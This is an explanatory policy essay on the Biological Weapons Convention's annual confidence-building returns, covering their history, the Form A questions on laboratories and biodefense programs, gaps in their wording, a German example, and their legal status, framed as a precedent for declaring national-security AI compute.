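# Declarations of national biodefense programs under the Biological Weapons Convention, and what they suggest about declaring national-security AI compute

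## The Biological Weapons Convention and its annual forms

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. By September 2025 it had 189 member states, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that serves the treaty.

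BWC members have agreed to send one another, through the UN, a set of forms each year about their laboratories, their biodefense research and a few related matters. Diplomats call these forms confidence-building measures, or CBMs, and one state's complete set for a year is its return. A return is a declaration, meaning a state's own statement about its activities. Members do not submit to inspections, and nobody is responsible for checking whether a return is true.

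### What the treaty bans

In Article I, the Convention's central promise, members agree never to develop, make, store, obtain or keep biological agents or toxins in kinds or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Agents are organisms such as bacteria and viruses; toxins are poisons that living things produce; "prophylactic" means preventing disease, for example with a vaccine.) They make the same promise about weapons, equipment and delivery systems for using such agents in war or for other hostile ends. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already forbidden the use of biological weapons, and Article I does not expressly repeat that ban. BWC members have since stated that use would also violate the Convention, because a state cannot use a weapon without first possessing it.

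The ban therefore depends on purpose. Article I contains no list of forbidden microbes and sets no weight limit for cultures. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but growing the same strain in the same equipment to fill a bomb breaks the treaty. This drafting keeps the ban from becoming outdated as techniques such as genetic engineering emerge. At a September 1991 meeting, recorded in the Third BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992), members reaffirmed that Article I covers agents harmful to animals and plants as well as to people, and agents that scientists have altered or created artificially.

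An outsider cannot tell the purpose of a building or a fermenter by looking at it. The type and quantity of an agent give some evidence, since a tonne of dried spores would be hard to explain as vaccine research, but much of the work that matters happens on a far smaller scale. Purpose is especially hard to judge in biodefense programs, the research and development by which states try to protect themselves against biological weapons. The BWC permits these programs, but to learn whether a mask, a detector or a vaccine would work in an attack, researchers may need to handle the same agents an attacker would choose, and sometimes to make them airborne.

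In 1991, the convention's members agreed that experiments releasing harmful pathogens or toxins in the open air are inconsistent with Article I, but only if the release has no protective or other peaceful justification, so whether an experiment is allowed still depends on its purpose. To outsiders, a defensive program and the early stages of an offensive one can look much alike. A state that keeps a large defensive program secret gives its rivals reason to suspect it, even if it is fully complying with the treaty.

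### Consultation and complaint in place of inspection

Unlike the treaty that bans chemical weapons, the BWC has no international organization with inspectors to implement it. It also has no routine verification, meaning procedures by which others test whether a declaration is true and complete. Negotiations on a protocol to strengthen the treaty began in the 1990s and broke down in 2001. In 2022, members set up a working group whose seven topics include verification. Its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a conference in 2027.

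For this reason commentators often describe the BWC as weak. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), Richard Guthrie, who reports on the Geneva meetings, accepts that the treaty lacks institutions and formal verification. But he notes that biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century as many had feared, and he credits the BWC with a major part in that. His claim is difficult to test because nobody can observe how many states would have built such weapons without the treaty. It also concerns the ban itself, which leaves open whether the annual forms contributed.

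A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can either consult or make a complaint. Under Article V, members undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem in applying the Convention. They agreed on the procedure at their conferences of 1986 and 1991. A state with a concern may raise it privately with the state it suspects. It may also ask the depositaries (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which keep the treaty's official records) to call a formal consultative meeting. The depositaries must then hold a preparatory meeting within 30 days of the request, and the formal meeting must follow within 60 days of the request. The formal meeting may consider any problem, draw on technical experts, suggest ways to clear up remaining ambiguities and start procedures within the UN. In 1991 members also promised to respond promptly and specifically to any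 allegation that they had broken the treaty. However, the procedure does not allow other members into a laboratory without the consent of the state that runs it.

Under Article VI, a member that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate, and all members undertake to cooperate with the investigation. The complaint should include all possible evidence that it is valid, so the accuser needs much of the proof before an investigation begins. Any of the Council's five permanent members, all of which belong to the BWC, can also veto a decision to investigate. No state had used the article by the time of the 1991 conference. Russia used it in 2022, with allegations against the United States and Ukraine, and the Council rejected them.

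### How the annual forms came about

The CBMs grew out of suspicions that neither article had settled. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the United States suspected that the anthrax had leaked from the facility and that the Soviet Union had breached the BWC. In the early 1980s the United States also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. The Soviet Union denied this, and a number of scientists disputed it.

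The Second Review Conference met in Geneva from 8 to 26 September 1986. BWC members hold these conferences roughly every five years to review the treaty, and can agree further measures there by consensus. According to *Second treaty review conference calls for measures to strengthen biological weapons ban*, a report on the outcome, 63 of the 103 members at the time took part. They agreed to exchange information so that fewer "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" would arise between them, and so that countries would work together more on peaceful biology.

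That aim is narrow. Exchanging information can help a state with nothing to hide reassure others, and it can clear up an honest misunderstanding about what goes on in a particular building. But the 1986 decision gave members no way to catch a state that was willing to lie, and the Soviet Union was then running a large, secret biological weapons program.

The conference agreed on four measures, which the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) describes along with their later changes. Members were to exchange data on laboratories that handle dangerous material under very high safety standards or that specialize in permitted work directly related to the Convention. They were also to report outbreaks of disease that departed from the normal pattern, which would have included the one at Sverdlovsk. The other two measures concerned the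 publication of research and contacts between scientists.

This was only an outline, with no forms or timetable. Experts from 39 states met in Geneva from 31 March to 15 April 1987 to work out the details, with a World Health Organization specialist available to answer technical questions. They defined which kinds of laboratory the exchange would cover and what made an outbreak abnormal, and drew up standard forms for every measure except the one on publication. The first exchange was due by 15 October 1987. After that, returns were due by 15 April each year and would cover the previous calendar year. The UN would pass them on unchanged. The UN Secretariat had made clear that its regular budget would not pay for the exchange, and BWC members did not expressly commit to paying for it.

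The 1986 measures did not require a state to describe its biodefense program as a whole. The Third Review Conference closed that gap in September 1991 by extending the laboratory measure to national biodefense research and development. It also added three measures, on past offensive and defensive programs, on legislation and on vaccine plants. It introduced a cover sheet on which a state could tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare", in the hope that an easier form would bring in more returns. The suspicions that had prompted the information exchange remained after five years. The conference noted that some members saw "grave doubt" about compliance in certain cases, and that efforts since 1986 to resolve these cases had failed.

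Members have changed the forms little since then. In 1996 they acknowledged that some states had not filed and that some returns were late or incomplete, but they left the forms as they were. The conference of 2001 and 2002 ended without a final declaration and so took no decision on the CBMs. In 2006 several states proposed new forms and could not get agreement, though members did accept electronic filing, a national contact point in each state and a reminder three months before the deadline. The only revision of the forms came in the Seventh BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011), and it was minor. Members tried to make the forms easier to use and deleted Form D, on contacts between scientists. Between 2018 and 2020 they submitted ten working papers on the CBMs, proposing various amendments, but again reached no consensus. Any change to the forms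 needs the agreement of every state present, which largely explains why a state filing today answers much the same questions as one filing in 1992.

### The six forms and the office that collects them

UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures* lists the six forms now in use: A, B, C, E, F and G. Form D is no longer used.

- Form A: research centers and high-containment laboratories (part 1), and national biodefense programs (part 2).
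- Form B: outbreaks of infectious disease, and similar events due to toxins, that seem out of the ordinary.
- Form C: what the state does to encourage the publication of results and the use of knowledge.
- Form E: legislation, regulations and other measures.
- Form F: past offensive and defensive biological research and development programs.
- Form G: vaccine production facilities.

Form A bears most directly on military work, because its second part is for describing the activity that other governments are most likely to misread. Each state can make its return public or restrict it to other BWC members.

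The returns go to the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), an office in the Geneva branch of UNODA. BWC members created the ISU in 2006 and fund it themselves. It began with three staff, and in 2022 members agreed to add a fourth. Before the ISU existed, UNODA bound the untranslated returns into a document that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages in a mix of six languages, and sent printed copies to diplomatic missions in New York and Geneva. UNODA had no explicit authority to remind states that had not filed.

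The BWC Implementation Support Unit sends reminders, helps officials complete the forms, and keeps an electronic archive of every return since 1987, which members can search. There is still no budget for translating the returns. The unit has no mandate to analyze what they contain, and it publishes only basic figures on participation. If a government leaves a laboratory out of its return, no international official is responsible for noticing. Other members may notice, but only if they read the return, understand its language, and already know something about the laboratory from another source.

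### AI compute and the question

AI depends on physical equipment that governments could declare in a similar way. AI compute means the specialized chips used to train and run AI systems, and the data centers that house, power and cool those chips. National-security AI compute is the part that a state's military or intelligence bodies own, lease or use. If governments agreed to declare it as BWC members declare biodefense, each state would fill in its own form once a year, a small office would circulate the forms, and nobody would check them. States have filed biological declarations on these terms for almost forty years, long enough to show how governments behave when the subject is sensitive and the declarations go unchecked. We can use that record to consider what to expect if they declared their military and intelligence compute in the same way.

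## What a state is asked to declare about biodefense

Most of what a BWC member tells the others about its biodefense program goes into Form A. What counts as a complete return depends on the questions and on a few loosely worded phrases, so a reader has to understand both before faulting a return for leaving something out. UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), a handbook for the officials who compile returns, reprints the forms with advice on filling them in and examples adapted from real returns. The handbook has no formal status. Some of its advice goes further than what members have agreed, and UNODA describes that advice as suggestions only.

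The questions about biodefense programs, in part 2 of the form, date from 1991. In its summary of the 2011 changes, UNODA mentions part 1, on laboratories, but not part 2. The form still has the same two parts in UNODA's current instructions, *How to submit*.

### Part 1: laboratories with maximum containment

The World Health Organization (WHO) laboratory manual grades laboratories by their precautions against infection and escape. The top grade, biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) or maximum containment, is for organisms that usually cause serious disease and pass easily from one person or animal to another, and for which there is usually no effective treatment or vaccine.

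In part 1 a state lists every facility with a BSL-4 laboratory, whether it belongs to an army, a hospital or a company. For each one it gives:

- the name or names of the facility;
- the public or private organization responsible for it;
- its location and postal address;
- who pays for the work, and whether the defense ministry pays for all or part of it;
- the number of maximum-containment units and the size of each in square meters;
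- a general description of the work, including the types of micro-organisms or toxins "as appropriate".

UNODA's model answer comes from Australia, which listed four facilities. The largest is an animal health laboratory at Geelong. The national science agency and the agriculture department are responsible for it, and government and industry fund it. It has a maximum-containment laboratory of 90 square meters, two animal facilities totaling 127 square meters, and a combined laboratory, animal facility and insectary of 350 square meters. The other three facilities do diagnostic and public health work, and Australia states that its defense department contributes nothing to any of them.

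Even this careful answer leaves the number of units unclear. Australia's introduction gives a national total of four, but the four entries list eight or nine units, depending on whether one laboratory is counted as a single unit or as the two isolation units inside it. The introduction seems to use "unit" to mean a whole site. Floor areas are a better basis for comparing countries.

The BSL-4 threshold keeps part 1 short but leaves out a great deal. A state with no BSL-4 laboratory only has to indicate the highest biosafety level among its facilities that handle biological agents. New Zealand answered "yes" to level 3 and volunteered a paragraph about a laboratory near Wellington that its agriculture ministry operates. The "yes" alone would have been a complete answer, with no address, owner or number of laboratories. A state with a BSL-4 laboratory skips this question, so part 1 contains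 nothing about its level 3 laboratories.

UNODA says the strict requirement covers only laboratories at BSL-4 or its equivalent. But it encourages states that have no BSL-4 laboratory, or that do not use the international grading system, to report any laboratory that handles equally dangerous organisms. It also reminds them not to overlook laboratories for animal diseases.

The 1986 agreement also covered laboratories that specialize in permitted work related to the Convention, at any level of containment. That wording still appears at the head of part 1, but the instructions below it refer only to maximum containment. Other members will therefore learn about a level 3 military laboratory from Form A only if the state describes it in part 2.

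Some BSL-4 laboratories fall under both parts because they belong to a biodefense program. To avoid duplication, the state gives only the facility's name in part 1 and notes that the details are in part 2. Funding is the item in part 1 that most directly reveals a military connection. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, drew on the United Kingdom's return covering 2010 for a table of British BSL-4 laboratories. The table lists the Ministry of Defence as the source of funds for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down.

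### Part 2: the biodefense program

Part 2 begins with a yes-or-no question about whether the state has any national program of biodefense research and development. The form names the kinds of work that count:

- prophylaxis;
- studies of how agents cause disease and how severe that disease is;
- diagnosis;
- aerobiology, the study of living material in the air;
- detection;
- treatment;
- the study of toxins;
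- physical protection, such as masks;
- decontamination.

It then adds "other related research". A state with no program is supposed to answer "no" explicitly, which the 1991 text calls a null report, though the state can also tick "nothing to declare" on the cover sheet.

A state that answers "yes" then describes each program's objectives, main activities, total funding and funding sources. It states whether companies, universities or other non-defense facilities do some of the work, and if so, what share of the money they receive and what their research is for. It also supplies an organization chart showing the participating facilities and who reports to whom.

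UNODA illustrates this step with a German return covering 2011. Germany's defense ministry reported spending about €9.13 million, of which about €7.95 million went to the armed forces' own institutes. It also reported that about 13 percent was spent in contracted or other outside facilities. These figures are consistent, since the remaining €1.18 million is 12.9 percent of the total. Readers can check many returns this way and may catch careless answers, but the check cannot show whether the total is right.

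Germany gave much less detail about the contracted work. The defense ministry wrote that contractors supplied expertise and equipment in the same research areas as the rest of the program. It did not name the contractors or say how many there were, and the form did not require it to.

The last and most detailed step is a separate sheet for each main facility. The state gives the facility's name, address and location, and its laboratory floor area at biosafety levels 2, 3 and 4. It gives the total number of staff, then the numbers of military and civilian staff, and of scientists, engineers, technicians and administrative or support staff. It lists their scientific disciplines and estimates how many contractors work on the site. It also names the sources of funding, indicates whether the defense ministry pays, and gives separate funding figures for research, for development, and for test and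 evaluation.

The sheet ends with the facility's publication policy, a list of public papers and reports from the previous 12 months, and a short description of the work. That description should cover the types of organisms or toxins studied and any outdoor studies of biological aerosols, meaning fine airborne particles or droplets. Outdoor studies are the only kind of experiment for which the state must give a specific answer, and members agreed to restrict them in 1991. No question specifically covers aerosol work inside a sealed chamber, although a state could mention it under aerobiology.

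### Which facilities the wording covers

A state fills in a facility sheet for each government, university or private site that devotes "a substantial proportion of its resources" to the biodefense program. The form does not define "substantial", so one government could set the threshold at 10 percent and another at 50, and both could claim to have followed the instructions.

The instructions that precede the form contain a different test, referring to defense and other governmental facilities in which the program "is concentrated". This test depends on how much of the program a facility carries out, while the form's test depends on how much of the facility's resources go to the program. Suppose a government spends half its biodefense budget at a very large national laboratory, where the work makes up only 3 percent of spending. The program is concentrated there, but the laboratory does not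 devote a substantial proportion of its resources to it. A ten-person institute that does only biodefense would meet the form's test even if it received 1 percent of the program's money. An official filling in the form will probably apply the test printed on it, and could leave out the large laboratory in good faith.

Contracts can have a similar effect. If a ministry divides its research among twenty universities, biodefense may be a small part of the work at each, and then none would need a sheet. The return would give the share of money spent on contracts and a summary of the research, but other members would not learn where it took place.

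Whether a state must fill in a sheet also depends on what counts as one facility, which the form does not define. Germany's health ministry reported that it conducted its biodefense research only at the Centre for Biological Security, part of the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute. Germany filled in a sheet for the center. If it had treated the whole institute as the facility, it might have decided that biodefense was not a substantial proportion of the institute's work, which includes many other public health duties, and that no sheet was necessary.

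When biodefense researchers share a facility with others, the state reports only "the biological defence research and development portion". The declared floor area, staff and funding may therefore describe one department in a much larger building. This rule is sensible because a full count would make a hospital laboratory with a small biodefense team look like a large biodefense center, and would require the state to report on work unrelated to defense.

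The state alone decides where the biodefense portion of a facility ends. A diagnostic test for a rare disease may serve both soldiers and hospital patients, and the same technician may do biodefense and civilian work in one week. The form gives no method for dividing the technician's time, or a shared freezer room, between the two purposes. The state also does not have to report the size of the whole facility, so a reader may not know whether the form describes nearly all of it or only a small part.

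The geographical rule is broader, since both parts cover facilities on the state's territory "or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere". It therefore covers a military laboratory that a state owns and runs abroad, and moving a project overseas does not by itself remove it from the return.

"Jurisdiction" means legal authority, and "control" suggests practical command over a site. Neither word clearly covers a laboratory that one state pays for and another owns. The funder may choose the projects, train the staff and receive the results, while the host employs the staff and controls access to the site. The host would have to list the laboratory if it had a BSL-4 unit or was a main part of the host's own biodefense program. Otherwise, both governments could conclude that the form doesn't require them to declare it. Russia has proposed a separate form for laboratories abroad.

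### Whether civilian programs count

The form does not define "biological defence", and some of its wording suggests that the drafters had armed forces in mind. The instructions refer to "contractor or other non-defence facilities", as if defense facilities were the normal place for such work. The defense ministry is also the only funder named in the form. UNODA advises that this ministry will "in almost all cases" be responsible for any biodefense program.

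Other parts of the wording favor a wider reading. The form refers to "national" programs, in the plural, and the instructions mention "other governmental facilities" as well as defense ones. Diagnosis, treatment and decontamination are as useful to a city's emergency services as to an army. UNODA also tells officials to check with ministries responsible for civil defense, counter-terrorism and homeland security, in case they fund or run biodefense work.

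Germany took the wider view and included civilian ministries in its return for 2011. The interior ministry spent €5,179 on workshops for laboratories, and the health ministry spent about €5.9 million. Together with the defence ministry, they reported about €15 million. If Germany had counted only military work, it would have left out almost two-fifths of that money and one of the five facility sheets, and it could still have maintained that its answers were correct. The United States also gathers information for its return from both civilian departments and the Department of Defense.

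Reading part 2 as covering only military programs could leave out work that other governments would particularly want to know about. The US Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department, created the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) for threat characterization, meaning research into how dangerous a biological attack might be. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) describes such research as controversial, partly because the public has too little information about how officials decide what to study and how researchers study it. Under the military-only reading, a state with a civilian center like this would be asked for only the short entry in part 1, and only if the center had a BSL-4 laboratory.

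The wider reading is also a problem because it has no obvious limit. Most research on infectious disease involves diagnosis, treatment or the study of how microbes cause illness. If all of it counted as biodefense, part 2 would cover much of a country's medical research, and the projects that worry other governments would be hard to find. Germany's health ministry avoided this by reporting one specialized center, but the form does not require other states to limit their declarations in the same way.

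Members did not settle the question when they revised the forms in 2011. They could do so by adding a sentence stating that part 2 covers any program meant to protect people, animals or plants against deliberate attack, whichever ministry pays for it. That would include homeland security research and exclude ordinary medicine, although work that serves both purposes would still require judgment.

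More recent proposals are broader. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* recommends making the forms more rigorous and better suited to modern bioscience. *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience R&D* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, calls for more transparency in life science research generally. If governments reported on the life sciences as a whole, it would matter less which ministry's work counted as defense. But governments would also have far more to report, and some already struggle to complete the forms.

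### One military laboratory in a German return

Germany runs a military biodefense program and has published its returns since 2007, so anyone can see how it answers these questions. Its main center for medical biodefense is the Bundeswehr (armed forces) Institute of Microbiology in Munich. *Increasing Transparency in Biodefence* (Lentzos 2016) summarizes what Germany declared about the institute in its 2016 return. Filippa Lentzos, a researcher at King's College London, also toured the institute that August, when Germany invited representatives of 20 other BWC members to see it, so her account gives both the declared figures and some context for them.

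The table sets the figures from the 2016 return beside those for 2011, which UNODA reproduces.

| Item | Return covering 2011 | 2016 return, covering 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 laboratory area | 1,258 m² | 1,258 m² |
| Level 3 laboratory area | 67 m² | 67 m² |
| Total laboratory area | 1,325 m² | 1,325 m² |
| Military staff | 41 | 41 |
| Civilian staff | 24 | 24 |
| Scientists | 21 | 20 |
| Technicians | 38 | 39 |
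| Administrative and support staff | 6 | 6 |
| Total staff | 65 | 65 |

These details give a fairly clear picture of a modest research institute. It has no BSL-4 laboratory, and its BSL-3 area is about the size of a small apartment. In its 2016 return, Germany listed 36 publications from the previous year, described the institute's work in four short points and reported no outdoor aerosol studies. Germany also volunteered details of a biodefense conference the institute had hosted that April, with more than 500 participants from over 50 countries.

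The institute has no BSL-4 laboratory, so it would not appear in part 1. Yet it works with many agents and toxins that an attacker could use, as Germany told visitors before they arrived. Other members know the institute's size and staffing because Germany treats it as a main facility of its program and describes it in part 2.

Even so, the 2016 return does not show how much Germany spent on biodefense, because the defense ministry's total of about €9.1 million covers medical defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. The earlier return lists the institute's funding for 2011 as about €5 million, with 40 percent for research, 25 percent for development, 25 percent for test and evaluation, and 10 percent for education and training, a category that Germany added. Neither return gives the cost of individual projects.

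The staff total is also uncertain. The institute's director told the visitors that it had 18 externally funded, fixed-term posts in addition to the 65 staff in the return. If all were filled, 83 people worked there, and the declared figure left out more than a fifth of them. Under the 1991 instructions, states count people contracted full time for more than six months, which would normally include researchers on fixed-term contracts. But Germany could have left them out under the shared-facility rule if their outside funders were paying for work unrelated to biodefense. The return does not state whether Germany applied that rule. The total was 65 in both returns, so it may be a count of permanent posts rather than of people working there.

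Floor area does not show how much a laboratory is used. On the tour, one visitor asked why a room had a level 2 sign but no biosafety cabinet, the ventilated workbench that such laboratories normally have. The host replied that nobody was doing active research there, and that the institute labeled such rooms as level 2 to keep its options open. If Germany counted rooms like this in its 1,258 square meters, the return overstated the space in use. The form also would not show if another state had a small laboratory that ran day and night.

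States do not have to declare what a laboratory keeps in its freezers or what equipment it owns. The visitors to the Munich institute learned that it held 2,339 strains requiring level 3 precautions, and they saw autoclaves, incubators and gene-sequencing machines. Form A requires none of this information. An inspector judging whether a site could produce an agent in quantity would want to know about its production equipment, but a state can complete the facility sheet without mentioning any.

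The visitors also heard about collaborations with institutes in 24 countries. The form has no question about foreign partners, although some may appear as co-authors in the list of publications. That list leaves out the institute's unpublished reports to the defense ministry. Germany stated that these reports exist, but a reader cannot tell how many there are, what they cover or why the institute has not published them. The form also does not ask about future plans. A return covers the previous calendar year, so a project that begins in January need not appear until April of the following year.

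Germany declared five biodefense facilities in 2016. Someone with other information, such as budget documents, scientific papers or satellite images, might be able to check that number. A reader couldn't tell from the return alone whether there was a sixth facility, or a project that officials had decided fell outside the form. The 2001 dispute over projects missing from US returns was about this kind of gap.

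## What "politically binding" means

Members of the convention have promised to file a full return every year. Diplomats usually call this promise politically binding, which means that states have agreed to do it but have not made it a treaty obligation, and nobody can enforce it as one. Whether a state breaks a rule by leaving a facility out of its return, or by sending no return, depends on how strong that duty is, and members still disagree about this.

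*Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a paper by Lentzos for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, places the CBMs in the middle of three layers. The first layer is legally binding: Articles IV to VII of the treaty, which cover national laws, consultation, complaints to the Security Council and help for victims of an attack. The third is wholly voluntary. It includes Canada's assessment of its own laws and controls, presented in 2012, and a visit by foreign experts that Georgia hosted at a laboratory in Tbilisi in 2018. A state that never hosts such a visit breaks no commitment, because it never agreed to host one. The CBMs are in the middle because members did agree to them, but outside the treaty.

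### A requirement or a request

The argument that states must take part starts with the 1986 decision, in which members agreed that they "are to implement, on the basis of mutual co-operation," the measures that followed. UNODA concludes from these words that taking part is "a requirement for all States Parties", while accepting that the measures do not come from the treaty text. UNIDIR reads the decision in the same way. "Are to implement" reads as an instruction, and diplomats who wanted only to invite returns could have chosen a milder verb. The phrase about mutual cooperation is vaguer and gives some support to those who think each state may decide how far to cooperate.

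For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts in 2023 and early 2024, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations. They found substantial support for both readings, including among the delegations. Some interviewees argued that a political commitment is still a commitment. Several added that because members adopted the forms by consensus, the forms have the same status as other conference decisions, such as those on annual financial contributions and meeting dates. The decisions on forms and contributions both require every government to do something each year, but this similarity does not settle whether either duty is a legal one.

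Those who consider the forms voluntary point out that the treaty does not mention them and that members have since used softer language. Daniel Feakes, head of the Implementation Support Unit, told the BWC working group in August 2025 that later review conferences had "either urged or called upon" members to file, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025). He said the General Assembly's annual resolution on the BWC used similar wording. A United Nations text from the Assembly's 79th session lists the information exchange among the review conferences' "recommendations".

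People can urge others to do what they are already obliged to do, such as pay their debts, so the verb "urge" does not show that filing is optional. The General Assembly is a different body from the BWC conferences, so its use of the word "recommendations" does not settle what BWC members promised one another.

The lack of a penalty for not filing is another argument for the voluntary reading, but the same argument would make the ban on biological weapons close to voluntary too. A state that does not file may get a reminder, but no body can penalize it. Much the same is true of the treaty's legally binding articles. UNIDIR notes that the word "enforcement" does not appear in the BWC, that members use their own resources to judge one another's compliance, and that only the Security Council could enforce anything.

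The 1986 wording therefore supports reading the declarations as required, though a government can ignore the requirement with few consequences. Shearer and colleagues think the disagreement over whether declarations are required has probably contributed to low participation. Several of their interviewees said that, without a legal mandate, states share only what they want to.

Feakes reported that in many countries the official who compiles a return has no legal or institutional authority to demand information from other ministries and bodies. Article IV requires members to take the national measures needed to carry out the treaty's ban, but it does not clearly require them to pass a law that makes a university or an army laboratory answer questions for the forms. A return may therefore be incomplete because a laboratory did not reply, rather than because the government decided to hide the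 laboratory.

### The argument for a legal duty

Some lawyers' arguments could give the forms more legal weight. Article 31(3) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires an interpreter to take into account any later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. If the 1986 decision counts as a "subsequent agreement", it helps to define the duty to consult and cooperate in Article V of the BWC. A state that never filed could then be in breach of Article V. Other members could take that breach to the Security Council under Article VI, which they cannot do with a broken political promise.

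The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, gives this argument some support. It concluded that a subsequent agreement need not be legally binding to count in interpreting a treaty, and that decisions of treaty review conferences can contain such agreements. As an example, it cited the "additional understandings and agreements" that BWC members have adopted by consensus at their review conferences. The Implementation Support Unit's definition of these, which the Commission quotes, covers instructions on how to implement an article as well as statements of what an article means. The decision on the CBMs fits the part about instructions. The Commission also rejected the idea that conference decisions must be purely political whenever the treaty gives the conference no power to bind its members.

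But under the Commission's conclusions, a decision counts as a subsequent agreement only if the parties agreed in substance on how to interpret the treaty. One of the Commission's BWC examples, the 1991 statement that the ban covers agents harmful to animals and plants, plainly explains words in Article I. The 1986 decision instead set up a new activity, and members did not say that Article V had already required it. The Commission also warns that parties often adopt decisions without intending them to have any particular legal significance, and that many decisions only offer practical options for carrying out a treaty.

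Consensus does not fill this gap, because it means only that no delegation formally objected, not that every government shared an interpretation. Forty of the 103 members at the time did not take part in the 1986 conference, and the Commission says that courts do not easily treat a state's silence as acceptance.

Members' later conduct also counts against a legal duty. According to Shearer and colleagues, no more than half of the members filed in any year before 2021. The Commission regards inconsistent practice after a decision as a possible sign that states did not think they had agreed on an interpretation. But it adds that states may apply a treaty differently without disagreeing about its meaning, and some governments failed to file because they lacked staff or expertise, so the missing returns are ambiguous evidence. Delegations' open disagreement about whether they have to file is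 stronger evidence, since the Commission holds that conflicting positions rule out an agreement. A supporter of the legal duty could answer that members did agree in 1986 and that a later dispute does not normally cancel an earlier agreement. That answer works only if the 1986 agreement was about how to interpret the treaty.

Even a successful argument would face a difficulty in the wording of Article V, which is about solving problems that arise under the Convention. An annual report on a laboratory that nobody has questioned is hard to describe as solving a problem, although members adopted the forms partly to prevent doubts from arising.

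The Commission says that a conference decision may have a more modest legal effect when combined with a treaty duty to cooperate, so that parties should give the decision "due regard". It cites a judgment of the International Court of Justice on whaling in the Antarctic. Article V of the BWC contains such a duty. On this view, a BWC member has no legal obligation to file, but it should at least consider the request seriously and in good faith. The law probably requires no more than that. Some governments would like to make the forms fully binding, which suggests that they are not fully binding now.

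### Declarations and verification

In the same statement to the working group, Feakes said that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and that members had not designed them to assess compliance. Three of the six CBM forms have the word "declaration" in their titles, but Feakes was using the word in a narrower sense than the everyday one. The difference is easier to see beside three other terms that people often use loosely.

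- Transparency is the broadest term. It covers anything a state does to let others see its activities, such as publishing a budget or inviting foreign scientists into a laboratory, whether or not it promised to do so.
- A confidence-building measure is an agreed form of transparency. States settle in advance what they will tell one another and when, in the hope of reducing suspicion.
- A declaration inside a verification regime is a statement that a treaty requires and that others can test. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare relevant facilities and international inspectors visit them.
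- Verification is the testing itself, by inspection or other means.

In a verification regime, inspectors can check a state's declaration. If a state declares four production units and the inspectors find five, the state has to explain the difference. A BWC return may contain the same kind of statement, but no inspector will count the units. Feakes's narrow usage keeps officials from assuming that a filed form has been verified.

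In ordinary English, however, a person can declare something that nobody checks, and the BWC's documents use the word this way. Form E is a "declaration of legislation, regulations and other measures", the titles of Forms F and G also begin with "declaration", and the cover sheet has a "nothing to declare" box. Feakes described members as "declaring information" in their returns a few minutes after saying that CBMs were not declarations. Form A uses the more neutral word "exchange" in both its parts. In the everyday sense, all of these forms are declarations, though unverified ones.

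According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), some analysts see confidence-building and verification as distinct activities, while many others see them as points on a continuum from informal arrangements to legally binding ones. The continuum fairly describes the information involved. A more detailed form would give other governments more to compare with what they already know, and deciding what states need to learn about one another helps prepare for designing a verification system. But even a very detailed form would not give anyone the right to enter a building. CBW Events also reports broad agreement that the forms are not detailed enough to assess compliance.

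The terms also matter in negotiations. Some members see voluntary transparency measures as a distraction from formal verification, while others see them as a way to test ideas for it. Members adopted the CBMs in 1986 as a compromise after calls for a legally binding verification system, and UNIDIR describes them as an interim measure. A government that still wants such a system has reason to object if others treat the CBMs as a replacement.

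### Three ways to fall short

A state that never files has failed to do what members agreed in 1986 and 1991. On the stricter reading it has broken a political commitment, and on the voluntary reading it has only ignored a request, but it has not clearly broken the treaty on either reading. Not filing does not breach Article I, which bans weapons and does not require reports. If another member raises a specific concern and the state refuses to discuss it, that refusal could breach Article V, even if the state has filed every year.

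A blank form is harder to classify because it can be a complete and honest answer. A small country with no biodefense program, maximum-containment laboratory or vaccine plant may tick "nothing to declare" for all three, and has then done exactly what the cover sheet asks. The same tick for Form E, which covers legislation, can also be accurate, but it may reveal a breach of the Convention itself. Article IV is legally binding, and a state with no relevant laws or other measures at all may have neglected its duty under it.

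A state that has laboratories or a program to report but leaves those pages empty has not given the information that members agreed to exchange. Yet Shearer and colleagues found that the CBMs have no minimum threshold and that a state may send only part of a return. Japan and other members have encouraged first-time filers to begin with a single form and add the rest over several years. An empty page may therefore mean that the state is still adding forms, overlooked the page or refused to fill it in. Even a tick on the cover sheet can be unclear, because members answer its questions in different ways, as the Implementation Support Unit has noticed.

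A state that answers "nothing to declare" when it knows it has a biodefense program is making a false statement. A false return breaks the political commitment more seriously than a missing one, because other governments may rely on it. If a return is missing, they at least know they have no answer. But the treaty contains no rule about the accuracy of the forms.

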